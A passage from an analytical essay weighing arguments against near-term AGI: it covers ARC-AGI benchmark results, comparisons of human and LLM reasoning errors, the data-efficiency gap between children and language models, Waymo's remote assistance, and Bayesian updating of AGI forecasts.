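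ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning, and Astra's notes are consistent with that. In a game where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured parts, Astra invented a shorthand for the parts and listed its planned changes in order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze in tu93, then wrote more programs to handle the guards and patrols. ARC Prize attributes the results of that test to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no scratch pad and couldn't run code.

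Astra needs little experience of each new game, but its action counts don't show how much related experience it needed beforehand. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Instead, Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter, and about half as many on average. This is weaker evidence against a lasting gap than it looks, because the count excludes everything the model works out between actions, and the human baseline comes from people playing for the first time. A model that had practised on hundreds of similar games would also need less exploration.

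Astra is still expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted and another $5 if they completed it, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for a fixed level of ability, the difference would disappear in one to two years. Brute force doesn't explain the score, because Astra's runs in the Provider Adapter cost less than its runs in the Standard harness at every reasoning setting, and scored higher.

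A new version is the best way to tell the two readings apart, because developers have had no time to prepare for its format. The best models started at about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which favours a lasting gap. But ARC Prize looks for puzzles that are hard for current AI, so a low first score is partly a result of the design. A high first score on the next version would therefore be stronger evidence of general improvement than a low one would be of targeted training.

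ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most work, and the organisation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. Even so, the record counts against treating a low score on a new puzzle as a sign that AGI is many years away. Models went from 3.0% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in 14 months, and from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six. Developers made these gains, whether through general progress or targeted training, well within the period that matters for near-term AGI.

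## Do people make the same errors?

The argument from errors assumes that people who took the same test in the same way would not fail as LLMs do, though sceptics seldom state this premise. ARC Prize checked it for its games, but Apple's researchers did not check it for the Tower of Hanoi or their other puzzles. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that researchers are sceptical about the scores of AI systems but give little thought to how they choose and score the people they compare them with. One resulting bias, which he calls "anthropofabulation", is judging a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, a researcher may expect near-perfect grammar from a neural network while ignoring people's slips.

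### Competence and performance

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies to machines a distinction that linguists and child psychologists have long used. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a given test. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form, so the slip is a failure of performance. Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks competence.

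In psychologists' tests, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect unsupported things to fall. They probably drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. A better test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak would have been.

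Good performance can mislead too, as when a student cheats. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that LLM researchers usually doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise warns against both attributing human abilities to a model too easily and dismissing an ability because the model shows it in an unfamiliar way.

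### Same instructions, same practice, same aids

In a fair comparison, people and models get the same instructions, the same amount of practice and equivalent aids, such as paper for a person and room for a model to write out its working. Identical conditions can sometimes be unfair. Money doesn't motivate rats, for example, so a psychologist who studies how rewards affect learning gives rats water and adults money.

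Changing the test conditions can reverse a result. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty", where each verb has to agree with a noun some distance away, and people did better. But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

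The format of a test can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models on the same problems in a more and a less demanding format. In the more demanding grammar test, for example, they asked a model whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" was more correct. In the less demanding one, they only checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. For reasoning problems, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given ones.

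The models generally did better in the less demanding format. The gap shrank as models grew, significantly on three of the four tasks, and also shrank during training on both tasks where Hu and Frank measured this. Two families of models did little better than guessing when asked directly about grammar. All 13 models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and no post-training, so they are far behind the models of 2026. If the trend continues, an awkward format is unlikely to explain a leading model's errors, though it may explain a small model's.

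GPT models did worse than people at continuing a series of letters in shuffled alphabets, and the dispute over why is partly about whether people had an aid that the models lacked. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the task requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models could not do reliably without running code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they work. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. If so, the models may have failed at the counting rather than the analogy.

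Anyone could explain away any failure this way, so the explanation needs a test. If an obstacle caused the failure, removing the obstacle should remove the failure. Firestone describes a case where no such obstacle explained the failure. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. People and networks had the same labels, the images were simple, and even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Those networks were not LLMs, but the case shows that a fair comparison can support the sceptic.

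### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested the hidden premise in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 46 LLMs and 142 people. Each person answered 55 of the questions. One question was "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." The answer is still "North of", because turning around doesn't move Chicago.

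People got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy depended on details that should not matter, and so did the models'. The table compares people with gemma-4-12b, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The model's margin is its raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one, so a negative margin means the wrong answer scored higher.

| Kind of question | People's accuracy | gemma-4-12b's average margin |
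|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | +15.7 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | +2.7 |
| Front, back, left or right of a distant place | 75% | +4.5 |
| Front, back, left or right of a nearby object | 67% | +1.3 |
| Compass direction of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass direction of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

A single word could mislead both people and models. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both tend to get this wrong. When the question gave the outcome and asked where the soup was, people mostly answered correctly. In a follow-up that changed only the name of the food, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

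Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that some of these questions are ambiguous. Readers usually assume that a story mentions the stove for a reason, so many may have pictured the stew being heated. A score below 1% on a two-way choice suggests that nearly everyone read the question differently from its authors, not that they couldn't reason about heat. But a sceptic who excuses people on these grounds should excuse LLMs too, since the models that subtracted the small kiwis also treated a detail in a word problem as if it were there for a reason.

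Across the 22 conditions (11 categories, each asking for either a cause or an outcome), human accuracy and gemma-4-12b's margin correlated at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. This figure overstates how similar models and people are in general, because Studdiford and Lupyan highlighted gemma-4-12b for fitting the human data best, and because averaging over a condition hides disagreement about single questions. On the follow-up questions, which differed only in details such as coffee or stew, the correlation was 0.40. But the broad pattern did appear in other models, including the greater difficulty of compass directions for nearby objects.

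Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan gave the test to a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.60, and people often wrote justifications for their wrong answers. According to the paper, a first error made a second one 3.84 times as likely, but the comparison is unclear if only wrongly answered questions were repeated. The methods section also gives the group's size as 49, not 70. Because of these two problems, the finding that errors persist is more believable than the exact size of the effect.

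These results count against the premise that people would not fail in the same way, at least for everyday questions and mid-sized models. The evidence is weaker for the best models. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, well above the human 71%, but their errors predicted human errors less well. Gemma-4-12b, the closest match to people, got only 61%. High accuracy partly explains the weaker match, because a model that gets 90% right misses only about 43 of the 433 questions, too few to follow the human pattern closely. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, so it may have found the same questions difficult and worked through them.

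On this test, the leading models avoided many of the mistakes people make, so a critic of the error argument can't say these models make the same mistakes as people. The result counts against the sceptic's premise more than equal performance would, but only for this kind of question. The study included no ciphers, olympiad mathematics or long procedures, where the failures of strong models are better documented.

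### What happens inside the models

A model could reason abstractly and still make the same errors as people if something else interfered with its answers. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause of these errors in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. They asked whether each head responded more to the structure of a question or to its incidental content.

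For each question, they wrote three variants that changed the relation, such as "South of" instead of "North of", and therefore the answer, and three that changed only the content, such as a mountain instead of a painting, and kept the answer the same. They then ran the original question with one head's activity replaced by its activity on a variant, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. A head was abstraction-sensitive if replacing its activity had more effect when the relation changed, and content-sensitive if it had more effect when the content changed.

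They then found that disabling content-sensitive attention heads in gemma-4-12b quickly reduced its resemblance to people, while disabling abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than disabling heads at random. The result was the same across 15 models. They concluded that both LLMs and people rely heavily on pattern matching, in which the whole content of a situation prompts the answer, for everyday reasoning.

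This is fairly good evidence about the models. But disabling the content-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more, and those heads tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage can spread to later ones. Some of the lost resemblance may come from the model working worse in general. The researchers did not run the test on DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, so it can't explain why those models do better. They also couldn't disable parts of a person's brain, so their conclusion about people rests on similar behaviour, which can have different causes. They don't claim that people can't reason abstractly, since someone who gets the painting wrong can step back and see the mistake.

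### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

The ARC puzzles allow a more detailed comparison, because a wrong grid often shows what rule the solver had in mind. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) analysed thousands of wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1. The human answers came from a dataset of over 1,700 people, and the machine answers from two reasoning models with openly available parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was run at three levels of reasoning effort.

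LeGris and colleagues represented each error as a set of changes to a correct program. They gave an LLM the correct program and a person's wrong grid, and asked which few lines to change so that the program would produce that grid. They then ran each proposed program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong grid. A short program can solve one of the puzzles by colouring the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent error in this puzzle matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

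This method reproduced about half of the human errors, after the researchers had removed slips such as one or two wrong cells, and 51% to 63% of the machine errors. The errors had much in common:

- The wrong rules were simpler than the right ones. Programs for human errors were 14 to 22 percentage points shorter, relative to the correct program, than the method's own tendency to shorten programs would explain. The models' errors showed the same bias, most strongly at low reasoning effort.
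- Some wrong rules fitted only part of the evidence. About a fifth of the human errors that the method reproduced matched some of the examples but not all of them.
- The most common mistake was to use the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. It accounted for 45% of the reproduced human errors and between 43% and 64% of the models', though the two sets of puzzles were different.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers, which sort items into groups, to tell human errors from machine errors by the changes to the program. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, a classifier would rate the machine's error as more machine-like 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The clues were weak. Models added an arithmetic step in 10% to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people, while people more often left out a single drawing or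 colouring step.

The classifiers had more difficulty telling the stronger models' errors from people's. They scored between 57% and 63%, not reliably better than guessing, for Qwen, which solved 81% of the puzzles, and GPT-OSS at high effort, which solved 72%. They scored between 68% and 77% for GPT-OSS at medium and low effort, where it solved fewer puzzles than people, who solved about 60% on a single attempt. The stronger models also made fewer errors, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

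Yet people and models often failed on different puzzles. Success rates on each puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. This helps to reconcile the study with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that stronger models were less like people, because a model can fail on different questions than people do but still settle on the same kind of oversimplified rule when it fails.

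The models' errors may also resemble people's more in this sample than they do overall. About half of the errors fitted no small change to the correct program, and these probably include the strangest ones. The researchers also had to leave out answers with no usable grid, which made up 36% of GPT-OSS's failures at high effort. Most of these were of a kind that people couldn't produce, because they filled in a grid on screen. And both models are well behind the leaders of late 2026, which solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the study can't show what a leading model's rare errors look like.

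### Three meanings of "non-human-like"

When sceptics say that LLMs fail in ways people do not, they may mean that LLMs make more errors, different errors, or errors that are harder to foresee or catch. These claims need different evidence, and not all of them count against generality.

If models make more errors than people in a fair comparison, that counts directly against near-term AGI. If people handle a changed problem and a model with the same instructions and aids does not, the model has transferred its skill less well than they have. The best models now make fewer errors than people on everyday cause and effect, so the claim that models make more errors is false there. That claim holds up better for long, exact procedures done without tools, although nobody has shown how far people would get with those in their heads.

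Making different errors from people does not by itself count against near-term AGI. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. It might get different sums wrong, but it could still add any two numbers. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would lack generality, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Generality depends on how widely a method works, so an error is useful evidence only if it shows where the method stops working. Different puzzles are hard for people and for models, but that difference does not show where either's method stops working, since either could be the more general solver.

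Different errors can even be an advantage, because a person and a model that tend to fail on different puzzles can each catch some of the other's mistakes. The higher correlations between models suggest that a second model would be a less independent checker than a person. A company that wants to remove people from a job altogether would therefore probably have to rely on less independent checks.

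Errors that are hard to foresee or catch say little about whether a system can learn new things, but a great deal about whether anyone can leave it to work alone. Suppose a system processes *N* invoices with an error rate of *e*, and a routine check catches a share *c* of the errors. The number of errors that get through is:

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

A clerk processing 10,000 invoices might get 2% wrong, nearly always handwritten ones that a supervisor knows to check. If the supervisor catches 95% of those 200 errors, 10 remain. A model might get only 1% wrong, but these would be invoices that look ordinary. If the supervisor catches 20% of those 100 errors, 80 remain. The model makes half as many errors as the clerk, but eight times as many reach the accounts.

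When a model finds the same questions hard as people do, supervisors can use their own sense of difficulty to decide what to check. This worked better for gemma-4-12b than for GPT-5.2, and it would work poorly for the grid puzzles. Other ways of predicting failures are still weak, including the programs for spotting fragile correct answers to olympiad problems. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but people may also get worse at guessing where those errors are.

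If AGI is defined by the work it can do, this is a real obstacle in jobs where one unnoticed mistake does serious harm and nobody reviews the result. It is a smaller obstacle in programming, where tests catch many errors whether or not anyone expected them. It matters much less if AGI is defined by learning ability, since a system could learn a new game as fast as a person and still make its few mistakes where nobody thinks to look.

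## Must a general system learn as efficiently as people do?

The arguments from data exhaustion and non-human-like errors against near-term AGI are both much stronger if a general system has to learn from as little as a person does. Developers could then never make up for weak learning by adding text, practice tasks or patches. Hardly anyone denies that humans have far greater data efficiency than LLMs, meaning that humans learn more from a given amount of data or experience, but people disagree about whether AGI needs that efficiency.

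### How large is the gap?

Researchers have studied the gap most closely in language. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, they compete to train the best model on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases the limit on an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. By age 12 that comes to 24 million to 84 million words, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps this limit for the fourth challenge.

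A hundred million words is about 125 million tokens, and DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion:

33 trillion / 125 million ≈ 264,000

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) likewise puts the data gap between language models and children at five to six orders of magnitude. Warstadt and colleagues give only three or four, but the gap has widened because developers' datasets have grown enormously.

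One reason for the gap may be that children get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with the child's age *t*:

odds ∝ *t*^κ

If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally. Frank estimated that children's κ is between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise 2.7-fold between 20 and 22 months of age, compared with 1.1-fold if κ were 1. For small GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was close to 1. Frank suggests that κ is higher in children because their memory and processing speed mature, and because they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

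These results are weak evidence about how well a leading model learns a new word from a definition in its prompt, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Frank tested only what models learned in training. The data on children are parents' reports of what their children said, so some of the acceleration may come from learning to speak.

Bouchard's figure of 2,500 compares the playing time of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the real-time war game StarCraft II, with that of a human professional. Bouchard counts 60,000 years of AlphaStar playing against itself, and assumes the professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years without a break. Dividing 60,000 by 23 gives about 2,600.

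Bouchard deliberately made that assumption generous to AlphaStar. A professional's 20,000 hours of practice amount to only 2.3 years of continuous play, which raises the ratio to 26,000. Bouchard also leaves out the 971,000 human games that AlphaStar learned from first.

But the 60,000 years is probably the combined practice of many agents. DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another, and bit-tech quotes it as saying that each agent in an early version experienced up to 200 years of play, about nine times Bouchard's 23 years. A fair count probably lies between one agent's practice and the whole league's, since an agent needs its opponents but a professional also benefits from other players' practice. The 200-year figure may be too low for the later version in *RL for starcraft*, which ranked above 99.8% of human players. Either way, AlphaStar is not an LLM, so its ratio is a poor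 guide to how much data an LLM needs.

The August 2025 essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's robotaxis had logged millions of hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (DeepSeek-V4) | 125 million tokens | 33 trillion tokens | 264,000 |
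| StarCraft II (AlphaStar, all self-play) | 23 years | 60,000 years | 2,600 |
| StarCraft II (one early AlphaStar agent) | 23 years | up to 200 years | up to 9 |
| Driving (Waymo) | under 100 hours | millions of hours | over 10,000 |

### What the comparison leaves out

A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while an LLM starts with random parameters. The essay estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has tested, far more than engineers have put into any LLM. This makes it less fair to compare how efficiently the two learn, but a developer still has to supply whatever evolution gave the child.

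The human genome holds a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, while 33 trillion tokens of text take up about 130,000 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have given children anything like the contents of the web. It must mostly have given them a better way to learn, compact enough to fit in the genome, which suggests that current models lack such a method. That is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for one, although even a compact method can still be very hard to find.

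Children also learn from what they see. At Epoch AI's rate of 30 tokens per second of video, a child who is awake 12 hours a day until the age of 12 takes in:

12 × 365 × 12 × 3,600 × 30 ≈ 5.7 billion tokens

Adding these to the words cuts the ratio for language from 264,000 to about 5,700. This estimate is very rough, since a thousand glances at the same kitchen are worth less than a thousand different pages, but it shows how much the ratio depends on what counts as data.

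The comparison also leaves out how much more an LLM learns. The training text for *DeepSeek-V4* includes mathematics, computer code, scientific papers and technical reports in many languages, and no person masters all of that. Learning basic language may take much less text. On the BabyLM challenge's tests of grammar and understanding, the best entries, trained on at most 100 million words, outperformed Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on trillions, though entrants could reuse their text as many times as they liked. Warstadt and colleagues say that later challenges need harder tests, and that even very large models still do worse than people on many evaluations, so breadth accounts for only part of the gap.

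### Skills that nobody can train in advance

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so for him an inefficient learner cannot be AGI. His definition also accounts for how far new tasks differ from those the system has already met. If two systems reach the same skill at chess, the one that started with less knowledge and played fewer games is more intelligent by this definition. A fair comparison of an LLM with a child would therefore have to account for what the child inherited through evolution.

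The harder question is whether a system could do nearly all cognitive work without learning efficiently. Bouchard thinks it could not, because work is full of new ideas and situations. A journalist or scientist who can't understand a new idea until thousands of examples of it exist would always be too late.

The podcaster Patel (2025) gives a more concrete version in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him and an AI researcher that her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and next week the biologist will have another small task that nobody else has. He argues that people are valuable because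 an employer can explain such a task and leave them to do it.

The difficulty is partly cost, which is shared among the workplaces that use a skill. A $50,000 project to teach a model a common spreadsheet program costs 50 cents per firm if 100,000 firms use it, whereas a laboratory would bear the full $50,000 for a project to teach the model its own slides. Training in advance works for skills that many employers share, and Patel agrees that it makes sense for browsers and other common tools. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

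Patel also argues from how AI companies spend their money. If models will soon learn on the job, he says, paying to train them separately on browsers and Excel is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But a company that expects such models in three years still has products to sell until then, and Excel training could earn a return well before it became obsolete.

Patel's argument doesn't support a probability as low as Bouchard's. He thinks it may be another 5 to 10 years before AI can learn on the job as well as people do. He expects AGI, which he defines as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge work, within a decade or two.

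### Training once and copying the result

Those who reject the requirement point out that a developer needs to train a model only once, however many copies do the work. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on as much language as 264,000 children hear while growing up, and more children than that are born in the United States in a typical month. If a million copies of the model do useful work, the developer has used less language per worker than one child hears while growing up. This is a strong reply for skills that many jobs share, but it doesn't address the biologist's slides.

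For those, a model can learn from what its user puts in the prompt. It might be given a manual and ten labelled slides, which it could apply at once without any change to its parameters. The August 2025 essay doubted that models could pick up new ideas this way, because if they could, they would have been able to solve the ARC puzzles. Within a year, models were solving over 90% of ARC-AGI-2. By the essay's test, this is evidence that models can pick up new ideas from a prompt, though some of the improvement may have come from training on similar puzzles.

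A prompt is a poor substitute for experience on a long job, however. What the model works out disappears when the session ends unless something saves it, and long prompts take a lot of compute to process. In the essay's words, everything that current models do, "they do in their first hour on the job". GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, so the way a model keeps what it has learned also matters. The benchmark's games are much shorter than a job, so this result is encouraging about learning within a task but is weak evidence about learning over months.

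A model that kept adjusting its parameters after release would retain what it learned. Patel describes an idea from the researcher Beren Millidge, in which many copies learn in different jobs and a central model then absorbs what they have learned. That would let AI learn on the job in a way people can't match. Patel sees two obstacles. A copy that has worked as an accountant and one that has worked as a therapist may have changed in ways that don't combine, and the accountant copy will have learned clients' secrets that nobody else should see. Patel also expects diminishing returns, because the millionth copy working as a consultant is unlikely to encounter much that the others haven't.

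Speed and low cost can also make up for poor learning. A reader of Bouchard's October post suggested that AI could reread every mathematics paper, translate them all into a form that software can check, and search for results that combine to solve open problems. A person could never work that way, but AI doesn't have to work as people do to be useful. Bouchard answered that LLMs were only helping mathematicians to search, and that doing some useful things is far from doing all human work. His first point no longer holds, since AI was proving new theorems by 2026. His second still does, because few other jobs have such a large written record and an easy way to check the result.

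### The test of self-driving cars

Driving is a good test because it is ordinary work, full of small surprises, and companies have spent many years trying to automate it with systems that learn inefficiently. Another reader argued that cars that can't handle new situations were already far safer than human drivers. Bouchard replied that safety alone doesn't show that a car can do the job, since a parked car is also safe. Bouchard thinks self-driving companies make the job easier by keeping their cars inside chosen areas, and rely on remote staff and on engineers who handle local oddities. Bouchard also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI until 2022, as saying that the companies had moved the people out of sight instead of removing them.

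The evidence from 2026 favours Bouchard's critic on the amount of work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was serving 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). California's regulator recorded 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in the state that month, although the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

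The remote staff do much less of the work than Karpathy's remark suggests. In February Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. That is one for every 43 cars. Waymo's safety chief told the US Senate that they give guidance but never drive, as The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026) reports. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 full-time jobs:

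70 × 168 hours / 40 hours ≈ 290

If each car would otherwise need just one full-time driver, Waymo has replaced 3,000 drivers with about 300 assistants. This comparison leaves out cleaners, mechanics and engineers, and Waymo has not disclosed how often the cars signal for help.

Bouchard's point about the chosen areas is better supported. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of their size, which range from 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix. The dozen largest services together cover about 3,900 square kilometres. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo added about 650 square kilometres in five areas within a week in October. Even so, the total is only about 0.05% of US land, though a much larger share of Americans live there. Expansion at that pace suggests that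 much of what the cars learn in one place carries over to the next, but the announcements don't show how much preparation each area needed.

Waymo claims that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The same-area comparison addresses Bouchard's worry that the cars have easier roads, but these are the company's own figures, and Futurism notes that critics call the data cherry-picked. The cars also make mistakes that few licensed drivers would. US agencies are investigating several incidents in which Waymos drove past school buses while children were getting on or off.

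An inefficient learner can therefore do a lot of human work in a job with many surprises, so the strongest form of Bouchard's claim is wrong. But Waymo needed many years, millions of hours of driving and a lot of engineering for a single occupation, and it still hasn't covered most of the country. If every occupation took as much separate effort, this route would not lead to AGI by 2032. LLMs may need less effort per occupation, because one model already has some skill in many jobs and someone can review a draft report before it does harm.

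### Are people general?

People may not be the right standard for a general system. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, people are good at what they evolved to do, and seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

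Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The argument by Goldfeder and colleagues supports the view that AGI need not resemble a person. If people are specialists, a system could have different strengths from ours, as a chess program does, and still do most valuable work. But the paper still values efficient learning. It proposes aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and it measures progress by how quickly the system adapts to new tasks. On that point Goldfeder and colleagues are close to Chollet, though they reject his use of the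 word "general".

The paper also recommends a different technical approach based on world models, which predict what will happen in an environment so that a system can plan its actions. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, has long argued for this approach.

### A successor to LLMs

Even if AGI must learn efficiently and LLMs never will, some other system might. Bouchard expects a better approach eventually but thinks it extremely unlikely that one will go from first idea to working AGI within seven years.

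A reader who also doubts that LLMs will become AGI challenged this with the history of LLMs. In 2018 there were only a paper or two about them, which few people took seriously. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs, and they could pass graduate exams in almost every subject, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. The reader suggested starting from roughly even odds that the next approach would take seven years or less, and said it might already exist in some obscure paper. Its developers would also have far more chips and better software than the pioneers of LLMs had.

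Bouchard replied that LLMs were still not AGI after those seven years, so even on the optimists' view, reaching AGI takes longer than that. Other ideas have taken much longer to succeed. By Bouchard's count, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was invented 41 years before its breakthrough in image recognition. LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that carrying it out would take at least a decade. Bouchard added that researchers with unusual ideas struggle to get funding.

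These are good reasons to think seven years is optimistic, but they don't justify a probability below 0.1%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has already found the right idea and, if so, a 5% chance that developers could turn it into AGI by the end of 2032. Multiplying these gives 1%, ten times Bouchard's upper limit. A successor to LLMs may also need less time if it keeps most of what developers have built for them and replaces only the way they learn.

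Current systems might speed up the search for a way to learn as efficiently as people do. Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the method that people have sought for the better part of a century. However, evolution shows that a poor learner can find a good way to learn, since it works by slow trial and error and still produced children's ability to learn. That took millions of generations, so the example doesn't show that current systems could find such a method by 2032.

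Software can at least help to check progress on data efficiency. A BabyLM entry has a fixed amount of text and a standard set of tests, and Warstadt and colleagues recommend small training runs partly because they let researchers try ideas quickly. An AI system could try thousands. But a plausible idea may not help much. Many BabyLM entrants tried training models on easier text first, and mostly gained little. A method that works on 100 million words must also work on a full-sized model, and testing that takes months of training and a great deal of computation, however quickly an AI system can come up with ideas.

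## How far should this evidence move a forecast of AGI?

Neither a finite stock of text nor a strange pattern of errors rules out AGI by 2032, so a forecaster has to decide how much each should lower the odds. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if AGI is far off than if it is near. Two facts that sound equally bad for near-term AGI can lower the odds by very different amounts, as an example with illustrative probabilities shows.

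### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work by 2032. She then learns that developers will have nearly used up public human-written text by 2028. Developers are using text quickly whether or not AGI is near, so she gives this a probability of 0.90 if it is near and 0.95 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, her new forecast is:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 29%

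The shortage lowers her forecast by one percentage point. Suppose she learns instead that capabilities stalled for two years after the text ran out. A stall from 2028 to 2030 would use up half the remaining time, so she gives it a probability of 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is not:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 8%

A sceptic who cites the data shortage therefore needs evidence that progress will stall as a result. A forecast should depend more on how well substitutes for new text work than on when new text runs out.

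If text runs out and capabilities keep improving, the same estimates raise the forecast from 30% to about 44%, because the probability of that outcome is 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is not. Anyone who would treat a stall as strong evidence against near-term AGI therefore has to treat continued improvement as evidence for it.

The example implies a 38% chance of a stall. Dario Amodei's estimate in 2023 that a lack of data would stall scaling was only 10%. A forecaster who adopted his figure, but kept 8% as her forecast after a stall and 44% without one, would arrive at:

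0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 44% ≈ 40%

Two people who agree on how much text exists can still differ by ten percentage points in their AGI forecasts because they disagree about how likely progress is to stall.

The same reasoning applies to errors. Strong models still fail on some new variants of olympiad problems. If such failures have a probability of 0.85 when AGI is near and 0.95 when it is not, the forecast falls from 30% to 28%. The same failures in 2030, after four more years of work on them, would be much less likely if AGI were near. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the forecast would fall from 30% to 14%.

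### Errors of counting

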